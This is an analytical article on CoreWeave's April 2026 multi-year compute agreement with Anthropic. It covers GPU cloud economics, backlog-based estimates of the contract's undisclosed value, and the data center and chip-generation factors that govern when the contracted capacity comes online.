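# The April 2026 computing agreement between Anthropic and CoreWeave

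## The agreement and the two companies

On April 10, 2026, the American cloud company CoreWeave announced a multi-year agreement to supply computing capacity to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude family of AI models. Computing capacity, or compute, means the chips that run AI models and the power, buildings and networks those chips need. CoreWeave (2026) promised to deliver the capacity in phases, starting later that year, and said the agreement could be expanded. The companies did not disclose the price, but CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, described a "multibillion-dollar contract" in a television interview that day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). The deal gave Anthropic a new supplier in addition to Amazon and Google, on which it had mainly relied, and added another very large buyer to the handful that provided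 most of CoreWeave's revenue.

### CoreWeave

CoreWeave began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, a miner of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Miners at the time earned new coins by competing to solve a repetitive calculation. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suited the job because they do many simple calculations at once. Atlantic Crypto bought Nvidia's GPUs in bulk and rented spare ones to other miners. When mining margins shrank in 2019, it took its present name and made renting GPUs for all kinds of computing its business. The big demand came later, with the boom in AI training that began in earnest in 2023, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal* (2026). Models like Claude work mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers. GPUs do this well, and CoreWeave already knew how to buy and run them.

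The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on March 28, 2025 at $40 each, raising $1.5 billion at a valuation of about $23 billion. Private investors had last valued it at the same figure, as Fortune (2025) reported a few weeks earlier, so the listing brought no step up in price even though revenue had grown about eightfold in the year before. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives the growth since 2023:

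| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $229 million | $1.9 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Net loss | $594 million | $863 million | $1.2 billion |
| Data centers at year-end | 10 | 32 | 43 |
| Active power at year-end | about 70 MW | about 360 MW | over 850 MW |

CoreWeave's revenue for 2025 was $5.13 billion. Its losses also grew, which it attributes to heavy spending on expansion. The average power of its data centers rose from 7 megawatts in 2023 to about 20 in 2025.

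Growth has not slowed since. CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, 168 percent more than a year earlier, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. That is about 70 percent of its revenue for all of 2025. As of late November, the company forecast revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion for all of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

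### Anthropic

Anthropic is a San Francisco company led by two of its seven co-founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. Its product is Claude, a large language model that answers questions, writes software and carries out longer tasks for businesses and individual users. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic was still private at the time of the CoreWeave deal. It went public on Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

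Anthropic, the customer in the agreement, needs far more machines than it owns and rents them from cloud companies. In October 2025 it described Amazon as its primary training partner and cloud provider, and pointed to Project Rainier, a cluster of hundreds of thousands of AI chips that Amazon built for it. Google was the other main source. Anthropic already used Nvidia's chips as well. In the same week as the CoreWeave announcement, it wrote that it trained and ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. The April 10 agreement made CoreWeave the supplier of some of its Nvidia chips.

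### What the customer of a GPU cloud rents

CoreWeave is one of the largest GPU clouds, or neoclouds, which are companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. Accelerators are chips built for AI computation. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips serve the same purpose.

A developer of Anthropic's size rents accelerators in clusters, because a leading model is too big for a single chip and training one takes thousands of chips. The accelerators are installed in servers and the servers in racks, and fast cables connect the racks so that the chips can work on one job. These links matter nearly as much as the chips, because accelerators that share a calculation must repeatedly stop to exchange results, and on a slow network they are idle much of the time. CoreWeave's newest connections carry 800 gigabits per second.

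The cluster also needs cooling and storage that can supply data fast enough. Dense racks give off so much heat that many need liquid cooling instead of fans. Software assigns jobs to machines and monitors the hardware for parts about to fail. Parts often break in a cluster of thousands of chips, and one faulty server can hold up a training job that runs across all of them. CoreWeave sells its monitoring system, Mission Control, partly on the promise of catching such faults early.

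According to SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave inks multiyear cloud deal with Anthropic* (2026), CoreWeave gives its biggest customers dedicated clusters, whereas cloud companies usually put several customers on the same infrastructure. Smaller users can pay for what they use without a long contract, but most of CoreWeave's customers sign up for a fixed amount of capacity over several years. At the end of 2025, the average contract ran for about five years.

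### Training and inference

Training, the computation that produces a model, is one of the two main uses developers have for rented accelerators. A model contains a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out more or less random. The training program feeds the model a piece of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Later stages train the model further on tasks such as writing code that passes a test. A large training run can occupy a whole cluster for weeks or months.

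Inference is the computation that runs a trained model. Every question to Claude requires it, and a long programming task may require it hundreds of times. A training run ends, but the need for inference grows with the number of users and the amount of work each gives Claude. Inference also brings in revenue, since customers pay for answers.

Training and inference make different demands on a data center. Users notice delays in replies, so it helps to run inference near them, and CoreWeave keeps some smaller sites for that purpose. Training can happen almost anywhere with enough power for a very large cluster. But CoreWeave designs its sites so that customers can switch machines between the two uses, which helps a developer that needs a big cluster for a new model in one season and has a surge of users in the next.

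### Megawatts and gigawatts

Cloud companies and their customers usually state the size of a deal in units of electrical power. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Chip counts are less useful because one generation of accelerator may do several times the work of the previous one, and chips from different makers are hard to compare. Power also limits how many accelerators a site can run, and a new electricity supply can take years to arrange. CoreWeave lists access to power first in its summary of the risks to its business.

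Google Cloud (2025) used both units to describe an October 2025 agreement that would give Anthropic access to up to one million TPUs and "well over a gigawatt" of capacity in 2026. If the two figures describe the same machines, each chip accounts for somewhat more than a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling and networking. Gigawatts are an imperfect measure of computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt, so a gigawatt of 2026 equipment is worth a good deal more to a developer than a gigawatt of 2023 equipment.

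CoreWeave reports active power, which is available for use now, separately from contracted power, which it has secured for its sites. At the end of 2025, it had a little over 850 megawatts of active power, just over a quarter of its contracted figure of about 3.1 gigawatts. The company aims for more than 8 gigawatts of active power by 2030.

### GPU clouds and general clouds

The largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are known in the industry as hyperscalers. They rent out accelerators too, but also sell many other products, including ordinary servers, databases and office software. Intrator has compared their clouds to minivans, which can take the children to soccer or move a couch, and CoreWeave's to a Maserati.

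The Maserati comparison comes from CoreWeave, which has a commercial interest in making it. The company argues that general clouds developed to run many small, separate jobs, while AI needs tightly connected machines, dense racks and software that can manage one job across all of them. Ratings by the research firm SemiAnalysis provide some outside support. The firm has rated AI clouds twice, and CoreWeave was the only one to get the top grade both times. The ratings are evidence of good engineering in 2025, but weaker evidence of a lasting advantage, because the hyperscalers have the money to build specialized data centers of their own, as Amazon did for Anthropic with Project Rainier.

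The clearer difference is in the chips. Amazon and Google design their own accelerators and have an interest in customers using them, while CoreWeave has built its service around Nvidia's and presents early access to each new generation as a main reason to choose it. CoreWeave also has no leading model of its own to compete with Claude, whereas Google has Gemini. The two groups are less distinct commercially, because several hyperscalers both compete with CoreWeave and rent capacity from it.

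### Commitments, backlog and run-rate revenue

Most of CoreWeave's long contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that the customer must pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses all the capacity that amount would buy. For example, a small AI laboratory might sign a five-year contract with a GPU cloud and promise to pay at least $100 million a year, which is its minimum commitment. If it uses only $80 million worth of capacity in the first year, it still owes $100 million and covers the remaining $20 million with a "true-up payment".

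On the day of signing, the GPU cloud has earned nothing, but it can add $500 million to its revenue backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts but has not yet earned. After the first year, it has booked $100 million as revenue, and the backlog from this customer has fallen to $400 million. Backlog can therefore rise sharply long before any machine is running. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave's backlog went from $30 billion to $55.6 billion in a single quarter of 2025. It reached $66.8 billion at the end of that year and about $132.5 billion by the autumn of 2026. Of the $66.8 billion, $60.7 billion was remaining performance obligations, meaning services under contract that CoreWeave had still to deliver. The rest was CoreWeave's estimate of further revenue from its contracts.

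The laboratory's own sales rise steadily from $5 million in January to $15 million in December, for a total of $120 million. In December the laboratory can report run-rate revenue of $180 million, because run-rate revenue scales up a recent short period to a full year. The common version, which The State of AI describes, multiplies the latest month by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this gives a fairer picture of its present size than last year's accounts do, but it does not guarantee next year's revenue. If sales dropped back to $7 million a month, the laboratory would take in $84 million over the following year and would still owe its supplier $100 million.

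Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had passed $30 billion by early April 2026, when the company signed with CoreWeave. It reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). If the run rate is one month's sales multiplied by twelve, that means sales of about $3.9 billion in one month.

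## What the contract covers and what was not disclosed

The contract between Anthropic and CoreWeave is private. Outsiders know about its terms from CoreWeave's short press release of April 10 and Michael Intrator's television interview that day. The release creates no obligations, but it shows which terms the companies were willing to make public. It is vague about most of the terms that a contract has to state exactly. It quotes only Intrator, and nobody from Anthropic.

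### The wording of the announcement

CoreWeave called the deal a "multi-year agreement", which could mean any length from two years up. A reasonable guess is about five years, CoreWeave's average. The phrase also doesn't specify when the term starts. It could start at signing, or separately for each batch of machines on delivery. If it starts on delivery, Anthropic would pay until mid-2032 for a batch that arrived in mid-2027 on a five-year term.

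The capacity was to come online "starting later this year", which puts the first delivery between April 10 and the end of December 2026. CoreWeave did not say how much of the total would arrive in 2026 or when the last delivery would be.

The release describes a "phased infrastructure roll-out", so the capacity arrives in steps, but it does not give their number, size or dates. Phasing lets CoreWeave spread out its chip purchases and lets Anthropic avoid renting a large block of machines before it has work for them. Phasing also delays CoreWeave's income, because its contract revenue depends on delivering the service and keeping it available.

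CoreWeave added that the roll-out had "the potential to expand over time". This could mean that Anthropic has an option to order more capacity on agreed terms, which would oblige CoreWeave to have the power and chips ready. It could also mean only that the two companies are willing to talk again. Unlike a willingness to talk, which costs neither company anything, an option would be valuable to Anthropic and expensive for CoreWeave to honor.

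The deal is meant to support the "development and deployment" of Claude. SiliconANGLE took this to mean that Anthropic would both train and run models on CoreWeave's machines, which is the natural reading. Other parts of the release suggest an emphasis on inference. Anthropic is to run workloads "at production scale", and "production" usually means live systems that serve customers. Intrator spoke of working with Anthropic "at the center of where models are put to work". None of this rules out training, and CoreWeave did not say how Anthropic would divide the machines. The contract may not fix a division, since customers can switch CoreWeave's machines between training and inference.

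Anthropic will use CoreWeave's "cloud platform", so it is renting a running service that includes CoreWeave's software and maintenance. For some of its other capacity, Anthropic leases chips and runs them in dedicated facilities, an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, according to Cape Fear Advisors' (2026) reading of its prospectus in *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter about AI and financial markets.

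Nothing in the release suggests that the agreement is exclusive for either company. CoreWeave described itself as joining a "growing ecosystem of infrastructure partners" at Anthropic, and said that nine of the ten leading AI model providers now used its platform. It did not list the ten or explain how it had ranked them, and the count does not show how much each provider uses the platform.

### What Intrator added

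Intrator called the contract "multibillion-dollar" that day. He also told Bloomberg that the capacity would include a variety of Nvidia chip architectures and that the data centers would be in the United States.

An architecture is a generation of chip design. Nvidia's newest on the market in April 2026 was Blackwell Ultra, with Vera Rubin due to follow. CoreWeave's expanded contract with Meta, announced a day before the Anthropic deal, covered some of the first Vera Rubin machines, and SiliconANGLE thought Anthropic might get them too. Intrator's "variety" implies at least two generations but does not identify them. The mix greatly affects what Anthropic is buying because the generations differ so much in speed. Older chips are still useful for inference, and a customer in a hurry may accept them because they are available sooner.

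The promised sites are in the United States, which rules out CoreWeave's European data centers but leaves several dozen candidates. Intrator described the deal as "multibillion," which means at least about $2 billion if he meant it literally. He gave no upper figure.

### What the companies withheld

The companies did not disclose the contract's price, its length, the power in megawatts, the number of chips, the sites or the conditions for either side to end it. They also did not say whether Anthropic prepaid or what its minimum commitment is.

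Outsiders would need both the total price and the contract's length to work out Anthropic's yearly bill, and they would also need the megawatts or chip counts to judge whether Anthropic got a good price. Knowing the sites would help them judge the risk of delay, since a late building or power connection holds up only the machines meant for that site.

Of the terms not disclosed, the exit rights may matter most. Anthropic probably owes a minimum sum, since most of CoreWeave's long contracts are take-or-pay. But such a contract can also let the customer leave if the supplier delivers late, or release the supplier if it cannot raise the money to build. Anthropic's exit terms with other suppliers vary a good deal. Cape Fear Advisors found in the amended prospectus that, from early 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreements on 90 days' notice. And $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment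 to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda does not secure the lease on a facility.

CoreWeave discloses the value of some contracts. The $21 billion value of the Meta expansion was public the day before, and the $22.4 billion that OpenAI agreed to spend with CoreWeave in 2025 was also public. One or both companies therefore chose not to disclose the value of the Anthropic agreement. One possible motive is that Anthropic was buying from many suppliers at once and did not want each of them to know what the others charged. When Anthropic later had to publish its supply contracts with other companies, it blacked out the chip prices.

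### Later filings

Outsiders could first look for the CoreWeave contract in a legal document when Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing on October 26, 2026. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) sorts them into groups, including five financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Broadcom and Google, and fourteen contracts that cover matters such as a chip lease, a credit agreement and two office leases. The article does not describe any contract with CoreWeave.

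The contract's absence does not show that it is small. US securities rules generally let a company leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless it depends on them substantially, and renting computers is ordinary business for an AI developer. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic had at least $475 billion in cloud commitments, of which at least $389.9 billion was for Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX's AI subsidiary and Microsoft. The remaining $85 billion or so includes Nscale and Lambda, and may also include suppliers that Anthropic did not name.

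Anthropic amended the prospectus on November 2 and again on November 10. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the later version with everything Anthropic's partners had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2026. It counted eighteen relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named four of them in their filings. Two, including the CoreWeave agreement, appeared in neither side's filings. The agreement appeared only in press releases that CoreWeave had "furnished" to the SEC and in a presentation for investors. Furnishing a document makes it public through the SEC but carries less legal liability than filing it.

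The same comparison shows that Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai, another cloud supplier, although Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to it over seven years. Akamai named Anthropic in its own filings and described the agreement as no longer immaterial to its business.

Cape Fear Advisors found some regularity in which suppliers name Anthropic in their filings. It divided the yearly value of each supply agreement by the supplier's revenue. All four suppliers with a result of 39 percent or more named Anthropic in a 2026 filing, while Alphabet and Microsoft, at 4.1 and 2.1 percent, did not. For CoreWeave, 39 percent of 2025 revenue would be about $2 billion. If CoreWeave behaved like those four, its silence would suggest that Anthropic pays it less than that per year. This evidence is weak because the comparison covers only seven suppliers, and one of them, Amazon, named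 Anthropic at just 1.5 percent. CoreWeave is also growing so fast that $2 billion would be only about 15 percent of the revenue it expects for 2026. Cape Fear Advisors drew no conclusion about the size of the CoreWeave contract.

Anthropic also disclosed in the amended prospectus that it received $5 billion of computing capacity under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, but it did not name the provider. CoreWeave could not have supplied all of it, because its revenue from all customers that quarter was $3.66 billion. CoreWeave's contract with Anthropic is also multi-year, not short-term. As Cape Fear Advisors noted, Bloomberg reported in October that Anthropic was a large SpaceX customer and spent about the same amount there that quarter.

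Nothing in these documents indicates that Anthropic has expanded the deal. CoreWeave's (2026) second-quarter results, reported in August, listed new customers such as Caterpillar and Grammarly, and existing customers that had bought more, such as Databricks. Anthropic was in neither group, even though it had signed up in that quarter. CoreWeave also disclosed more than $25 billion of net new commitments from the first weeks of the third quarter without naming the customers. An expansion by Anthropic could be among them, but no public information connects Anthropic to those commitments.

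### The $6.8 billion figure

Some websites put the value of the contract at $6.8 billion. One is *CoreWeave Signs $6.8B Deal to Power Anthropic's Claude* (2026), an article from Enterprise DNA, a company that offers data training and AI tools. The article credits the news channel CNBC but does not link to a CNBC report, so the figure could not be traced further.

The article has other weaknesses. It presents the $6.8 billion as a disclosed sum, although both companies had declined to disclose one. It describes the deal as access to Vera Rubin chips, whereas Intrator spoke of several architectures. It also claims that Vera Rubin gives 20 to 30 percent better inference throughput than "traditional virtualised cloud environments". This compares a generation of chips with a way of renting machines, and a cloud company could offer Vera Rubin with or without virtualisation. The writer seems to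 have merged separate claims about Nvidia's hardware and CoreWeave's service, and may have been just as careless with the price.

The $6.8 billion figure is unconfirmed. Neither company's filings support it, and neither Bloomberg nor SiliconANGLE gave a value when they covered the announcement. The figure is not absurd, however, since a contract of that size would match Intrator's description. Spread over five years, it would come to about $1.4 billion a year, less than Akamai's contract brings in.

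### An upper limit from the backlog

Even without the contract's terms, CoreWeave's revenue backlog gives a rough limit on how large the contract could be. Signings add to the backlog and earned revenue reduces it, so new bookings over a period are roughly the closing backlog minus the opening backlog, plus the revenue earned during that period.

The backlog had reached $104.2 billion by June 30, 2026, according to Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The table applies the formula to each period, and its latest backlog figure comes from EconoTimes. Each row covers three months except June 2026, which covers six.

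| Date | Backlog | Revenue since previous date | Implied new bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | $30.1 billion | | |
| September 30, 2025 | $55.6 billion | $1.4 billion | $26.9 billion |
| December 31, 2025 | $66.8 billion | $1.6 billion | $12.8 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | $104.2 billion | $4.7 billion | $42.1 billion |
| September 30, 2026 | $132.5 billion | $3.7 billion | $32.0 billion |

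CoreWeave's backlog grew by $37.4 billion in the first half of 2026, the period that includes the Anthropic agreement. CoreWeave also earned $4.65 billion in revenue in those six months, so customers must have added about $42 billion in new commitments. The Meta expansion, announced on April 9, accounts for $21 billion of that if CoreWeave had booked all of it by the end of June. That leaves about $21 billion for all the other contracts signed in that period, including Anthropic's.

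This remainder is an upper limit on the value of Anthropic's contract because it also includes contracts with other customers, such as Caterpillar, Grammarly and Databricks. It includes contracts from the first quarter too, before the Anthropic announcement, when the trading firm Jane Street and other customers expanded their business with CoreWeave. CoreWeave has not published enough information to subtract each of these contracts. If they totaled $5 billion, Anthropic's contract could be worth at most $16 billion. With a total of $15 billion, the limit would be $6 billion.

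The calculation slightly overstates new bookings because it adds back revenue that was never in the backlog, from CoreWeave customers who pay for what they use without a long contract. This makes the ceiling a little higher than it should be, but it is still a valid upper limit.

The $21 billion ceiling could also be wrong for other reasons. The formula gives net bookings, so if an existing customer canceled a $3 billion contract during the half-year, new contracts would have totaled $3 billion more than the formula implies. CoreWeave may also have booked only part of the Meta expansion by June. If it had booked none, the ceiling would be $42 billion. Backlog includes only what CoreWeave expects to earn under committed contracts. An option to expand would not count until Anthropic used it, so Anthropic could eventually spend more than $21 billion even if its original commitment was much smaller.

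Between Intrator's "multibillion" and this ceiling, the range runs from about $2 billion to $21 billion. A rough conversion into power shows what that means in machines. CoreWeave earned $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $10.3 billion at a yearly rate. Its active power rose from about 1 gigawatt to 1.5 gigawatts over the quarter, so the average was around 1.25. Each gigawatt therefore brought in about $8.2 billion a year. If Anthropic pays that rate on a five-year contract, the possible values translate as follows:

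| Contract value | Payment per year | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion (lowest reading of "multibillion") | $0.4 billion | 50 megawatts |
| $6.8 billion (unconfirmed figure) | $1.4 billion | 165 megawatts |
| $21 billion (ceiling) | $4.2 billion | 510 megawatts |

The power figures are probably too high. CoreWeave switched on nearly a third of its active power during the quarter, and some of that capacity had hardly begun to generate revenue, which lowers the average revenue per gigawatt and inflates the estimates. Even so, a five-year contract at the $21 billion ceiling would supply only about 0.5 gigawatts, compared with the "well over a gigawatt" that Google promised Anthropic for 2026. The estimate depends heavily on the contract's length, which was not disclosed; over three years, the same amount would pay for about 0.85 gigawatts.

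## How contracted capacity becomes running machines

When a customer signs with a GPU cloud provider, the machines it has ordered and the building for them often don't exist yet. Before the provider can bill the customer, it needs a site with power, a finished building, chips, working racks and the customer's approval. CoreWeave controls only part of this sequence. Utilities, developers and Nvidia control much of the rest, and a delay at one step can hold up all the others.

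### From site to bill

Suppose a customer orders 100 megawatts of capacity, enough for several hundred racks of current Nvidia machines. CoreWeave first needs a site with an electricity supply. A large new grid connection can take several years because the local utility may have to build a substation or strengthen its lines. Permits and scarce equipment such as transformers add to the wait.

GPU clouds secure power before they have a buyer for it. In November 2025, CoreWeave still had more than a gigawatt of contracted power to sell, according to its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The Anthropic deal probably drew on such power, because CoreWeave promised the first delivery within nine months of signing, which is too soon for a site built from scratch. The supplier also needs the right to use the site. Anthropic may now end its contract with Lambda, another supplier, because Lambda missed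 its lease deadline, the industry analyst Nick Patience wrote on November 19, 2026.

CoreWeave next needs a building. It leases much of its space from developers, who provide a "powered shell", a partly finished data center with electricity in which CoreWeave installs its own equipment. The developer and its contractors control construction. A large shell commonly takes a year or two to build, and shortages of electricians and electrical gear can delay it.

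Intrator told investors in November 2025 that shells were the real constraint and that power would be ample for the next couple of years. A year later, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) still called power the bottleneck. Both can be right, because a utility may have electricity to spare while a building lacks the equipment to bring it to the racks. CoreWeave has tried to reduce its dependence on any one developer. By September 2025, no data center provider accounted for more than about 20 percent of its contracted power, and it had started building its own sites, including one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania.

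Nvidia largely decides how many chips CoreWeave gets and when. Buyers usually order months ahead, and a shortage of memory, storage drives or network parts can delay a rack even when the GPUs have arrived. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave signed a multiyear deal for priority access to Solidigm's storage drives. It also took delivery of some equipment earlier than planned. Early delivery protects against shortages, but CoreWeave earns nothing from the equipment until a building is ready for it.

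CoreWeave has most control over installation and testing. Technicians connect the racks to power, cooling and the network, then run them at full load to expose weak parts, because new hardware often fails early. They also test the whole cluster and its network connections. This takes weeks to a few months, depending on the size of the cluster and the number of faults.

The customer then checks the cluster against the contract. It might count the working GPUs, measure the network's speed and see whether a long job runs without interruption. This can take days or weeks, and longer if the two sides disagree about a fault. Once the customer accepts the machines, billing can begin. The acceptance tests in Anthropic's contract are private.

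The steps overlap, with chips on order while the buildings are still under construction. In November 2025, CoreWeave expected most of its 2.9 gigawatts of contracted power to be in service within 12 to 24 months. That forecast is an average across sites at every stage, from bare land to nearly finished halls, so it is a poor guide to when any single building will be ready.

### The late data center of 2025

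On the same call, CoreWeave said an outside developer was late delivering a powered shell. Intrator declined to name the developer, even when an analyst asked whether it was Core Scientific, from which CoreWeave had leased about 590 megawatts. He blamed strained supply chains across the industry but gave no more specific cause.

CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast to between $5.05 billion and $5.15 billion. Analysts had expected $5.29 billion on average, according to Quartz's *CoreWeave stock sinks 9% after weak outlook offsets big AI deals* (2025). Actual revenue was $5.13 billion, within the lowered forecast.

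The value of CoreWeave's infrastructure not yet in service rose by $2.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, to $6.9 billion, and the company called the increase a direct result of the delay in finishing the building. At 8 percent, roughly the rate CoreWeave paid on a new loan at the time, $2.8 billion of idle equipment costs about $56 million per quarter in interest.

The customer agreed to a later delivery schedule and a later end date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract. The customer gave up months of computing during a shortage and will get them back only at the end of the contract, when the chips are several years old. It probably had little choice, because few suppliers could have replaced a large block of capacity at short notice.

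Intrator argued that such delays would matter less as CoreWeave grew. A delay to 200 or 300 megawatts is large relative to the 590 megawatts a company has running, while a 100-megawatt site opening a week or two late would have little effect on a company with 2.9 gigawatts. Growth would reduce the effect on CoreWeave's quarterly revenue, but a customer whose machines are all meant for the late building would still have to wait. Intrator described CoreWeave's infrastructure as transferable between clients, so the company could move that customer elsewhere, but only if it had suitable capacity that nobody else had reserved.

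CoreWeave expected to make up most of the delay by the end of March 2026. Its active power grew by only about 150 megawatts in the first quarter. It grew by nearly 500 megawatts in the second, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* (2026). Some of the catch-up may therefore have come later than planned, though CoreWeave did not give the size of the delayed site.

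### Phases and revenue

A large data center usually opens in stages. The developer may finish one hall while the next still lacks cooling, and chips arrive in batches. If CoreWeave held back every machine until the last hall was ready, the customer would wait needlessly and CoreWeave would lose income.

Delivering the 100-megawatt order in four equal phases, three months apart, would earn CoreWeave about $310 million more than delivering it all on the last date. At CoreWeave's rate of about $8.2 billion a year per gigawatt, each 25-megawatt phase earns about $205 million a year, and the first three phases would earn revenue for nine, six and three months before the last one arrives. The customer would also get nine months of use from the first phase and could find problems there before they recur in the other three.

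CoreWeave may count revenue only as it provides the service, even if the customer has paid in advance. If a customer pays $100 million in October for machines that start in January, CoreWeave records the payment as a debt to the customer, called deferred revenue. Starting in January, it converts that debt into revenue each month as the customer uses the service. Global Data Center Hub reported that CoreWeave's deferred revenue rose by $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

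CoreWeave warned in November 2025 that large data center openings would temporarily reduce its operating margin, because it begins to incur a data center's costs before it can recognize revenue from the machines inside. Any delay in between is therefore expensive for CoreWeave, even if the customer later pays in full.

### Contracted and active power

At the end of September 2026, CoreWeave had over 4.6 gigawatts of contracted power and over 1.7 gigawatts of active power. The table shows how both figures changed over the previous year.

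| Date | Contracted power | Active power | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | 2.9 GW | 0.59 GW | 2.3 GW |
| December 31, 2025 | 3.1 GW | 0.85 GW | 2.25 GW |
| June 30, 2026 | 3.7 GW | 1.5 GW | 2.2 GW |
| September 30, 2026 | 4.6 GW | 1.7 GW | 2.9 GW |

Until June 2026, CoreWeave switched on power about as fast as it signed for more, so the gap between its contracted and active power stayed near 2.2 gigawatts. In the third quarter, it added more than 900 megawatts of contracted power but only about 200 megawatts of active power, which widened the gap by about a third.

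This was partly a success in finding sites, and one quarter is a short period when a single large building can change the total. CoreWeave was also still roughly on course to meet its November 2025 forecast, which required it to activate most of the 2.9 gigawatts then under contract by late 2027. It had 1.7 gigawatts active by September 2026 after adding 1.1 gigawatts in a year, and another year at that pace would bring it to about 2.8.

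Growth in active power is expected to slow in the near term. CoreWeave raised its 2026 revenue and profit forecasts in November but kept its year-end target for active power at over 1.85 gigawatts, which implies adding only about 150 megawatts in the fourth quarter. Global Data Center Hub concluded that the extra revenue would come from higher prices and a different mix of sales.

At the past year's pace, CoreWeave would need more than two and a half years to activate the remaining 2.9 gigawatts of its contracted power. How long a customer waits depends on which building its contract covers, and Anthropic's buildings are not public. More than 1.3 gigawatts of the contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain, so it cannot supply the American sites that Intrator promised Anthropic. Even if none of that foreign capacity is active yet, at least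 1.6 gigawatts of the inactive power is in the United States.

Customers without a contract are in a harder position. Intrator said in November 2026 that demand was ten times CoreWeave's remaining 2027 capacity, and that 2028 was also heavily oversubscribed, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave shares jump 20% after strong earnings* (2026). Such ratios overstate demand if buyers ask several suppliers for the same capacity, which they have good reason to do in a shortage. But price increases also suggest that capacity is scarce. CoreWeave's management said prices rose about 25 percent across its products in July and another 10 percent later in the quarter. A customer that needs machines while it waits for its own must rent them in this market.

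In *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's data centers, Parekh (2026) wrote that the company was pushing its partners to build faster because each server it can use sooner could be very profitable.

### The arrival of Vera Rubin

CoreWeave signed with Anthropic shortly before a change of chip generation. In April 2026, The Next Web expected Nvidia to ship the new generation, Vera Rubin, in volume in the second half of the year. CoreWeave brought several racks of the Vera Rubin NVL72 system online in the third quarter and had made it available in its cloud by October 1, according to Patrizio (2026, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*). Each rack connects 72 GPUs closely enough that they can work on a model almost as a single machine.

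Capacity that CoreWeave delivers from late 2026 can include Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, but most of its fleet will be older for some time. CoreWeave's targets imply about 350 megawatts of newly active power in the second half of 2026. Even if all of that went to Vera Rubin, the new chips would use less than a fifth of CoreWeave's active power at the end of the year, unless they also replaced older machines.

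Anthropic's share of the new machines is unknown, since Intrator promised only a variety of architectures. The first phase could easily consist of Blackwell chips, with Vera Rubin chips in later phases. Anthropic would then be competing for machines with Meta, whose expanded contract starts in 2027.

The change of chip generation also affects how much a delay would harm Anthropic. If the contract specifies megawatts and lets CoreWeave supply the newest chips, a late phase could at least bring more computation for the same power. If it specifies a number of Blackwell chips, Anthropic would get the same machines later, when competitors already had faster ones. New racks can also cause delays, because they need more power and cooling than some existing halls can supply and technicians have less experience with their faults.

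Few older chips become available to customers who need capacity quickly. CoreWeave said in November 2025 that a customer with more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022, had renewed two quarters before its contract ended, at a price within 5 percent of the original. CoreWeave's management said that by the third quarter of 2026, prices for chips of that generation and the one before it were 30 to 50 percent higher than in the previous quarter.

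### Whether Anthropic's capacity is running

As of early December 2026, there was no known public confirmation that any of the CoreWeave capacity was running for Anthropic. CoreWeave had until the end of the month to meet its promise of a first delivery in 2026.

CoreWeave's active power grew by about 700 megawatts between the end of March and the end of September, more than the whole Anthropic contract would need even by the highest estimate of its size. But CoreWeave did not disclose which customers received the new capacity, and many customers had signed before Anthropic.

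The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence of a delay. A company is likely to announce that machines are running when it has a product to advertise, as Anthropic and Microsoft did in June 2026. *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that Anthropic had made Claude generally available that month on Microsoft's Azure cloud, running on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, where Azure's customers can buy it. The machines that CoreWeave rents to Anthropic can serve Claude's users without those users knowing where the computation takes place, so Anthropic has little reason to announce the day they start running.

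Patience expects Anthropic's first quarterly report as a public company to show how much of the $70 billion in computing commitments due over the next 12 months is for capacity already in service. But a company-wide total would not show whether CoreWeave had delivered its part.

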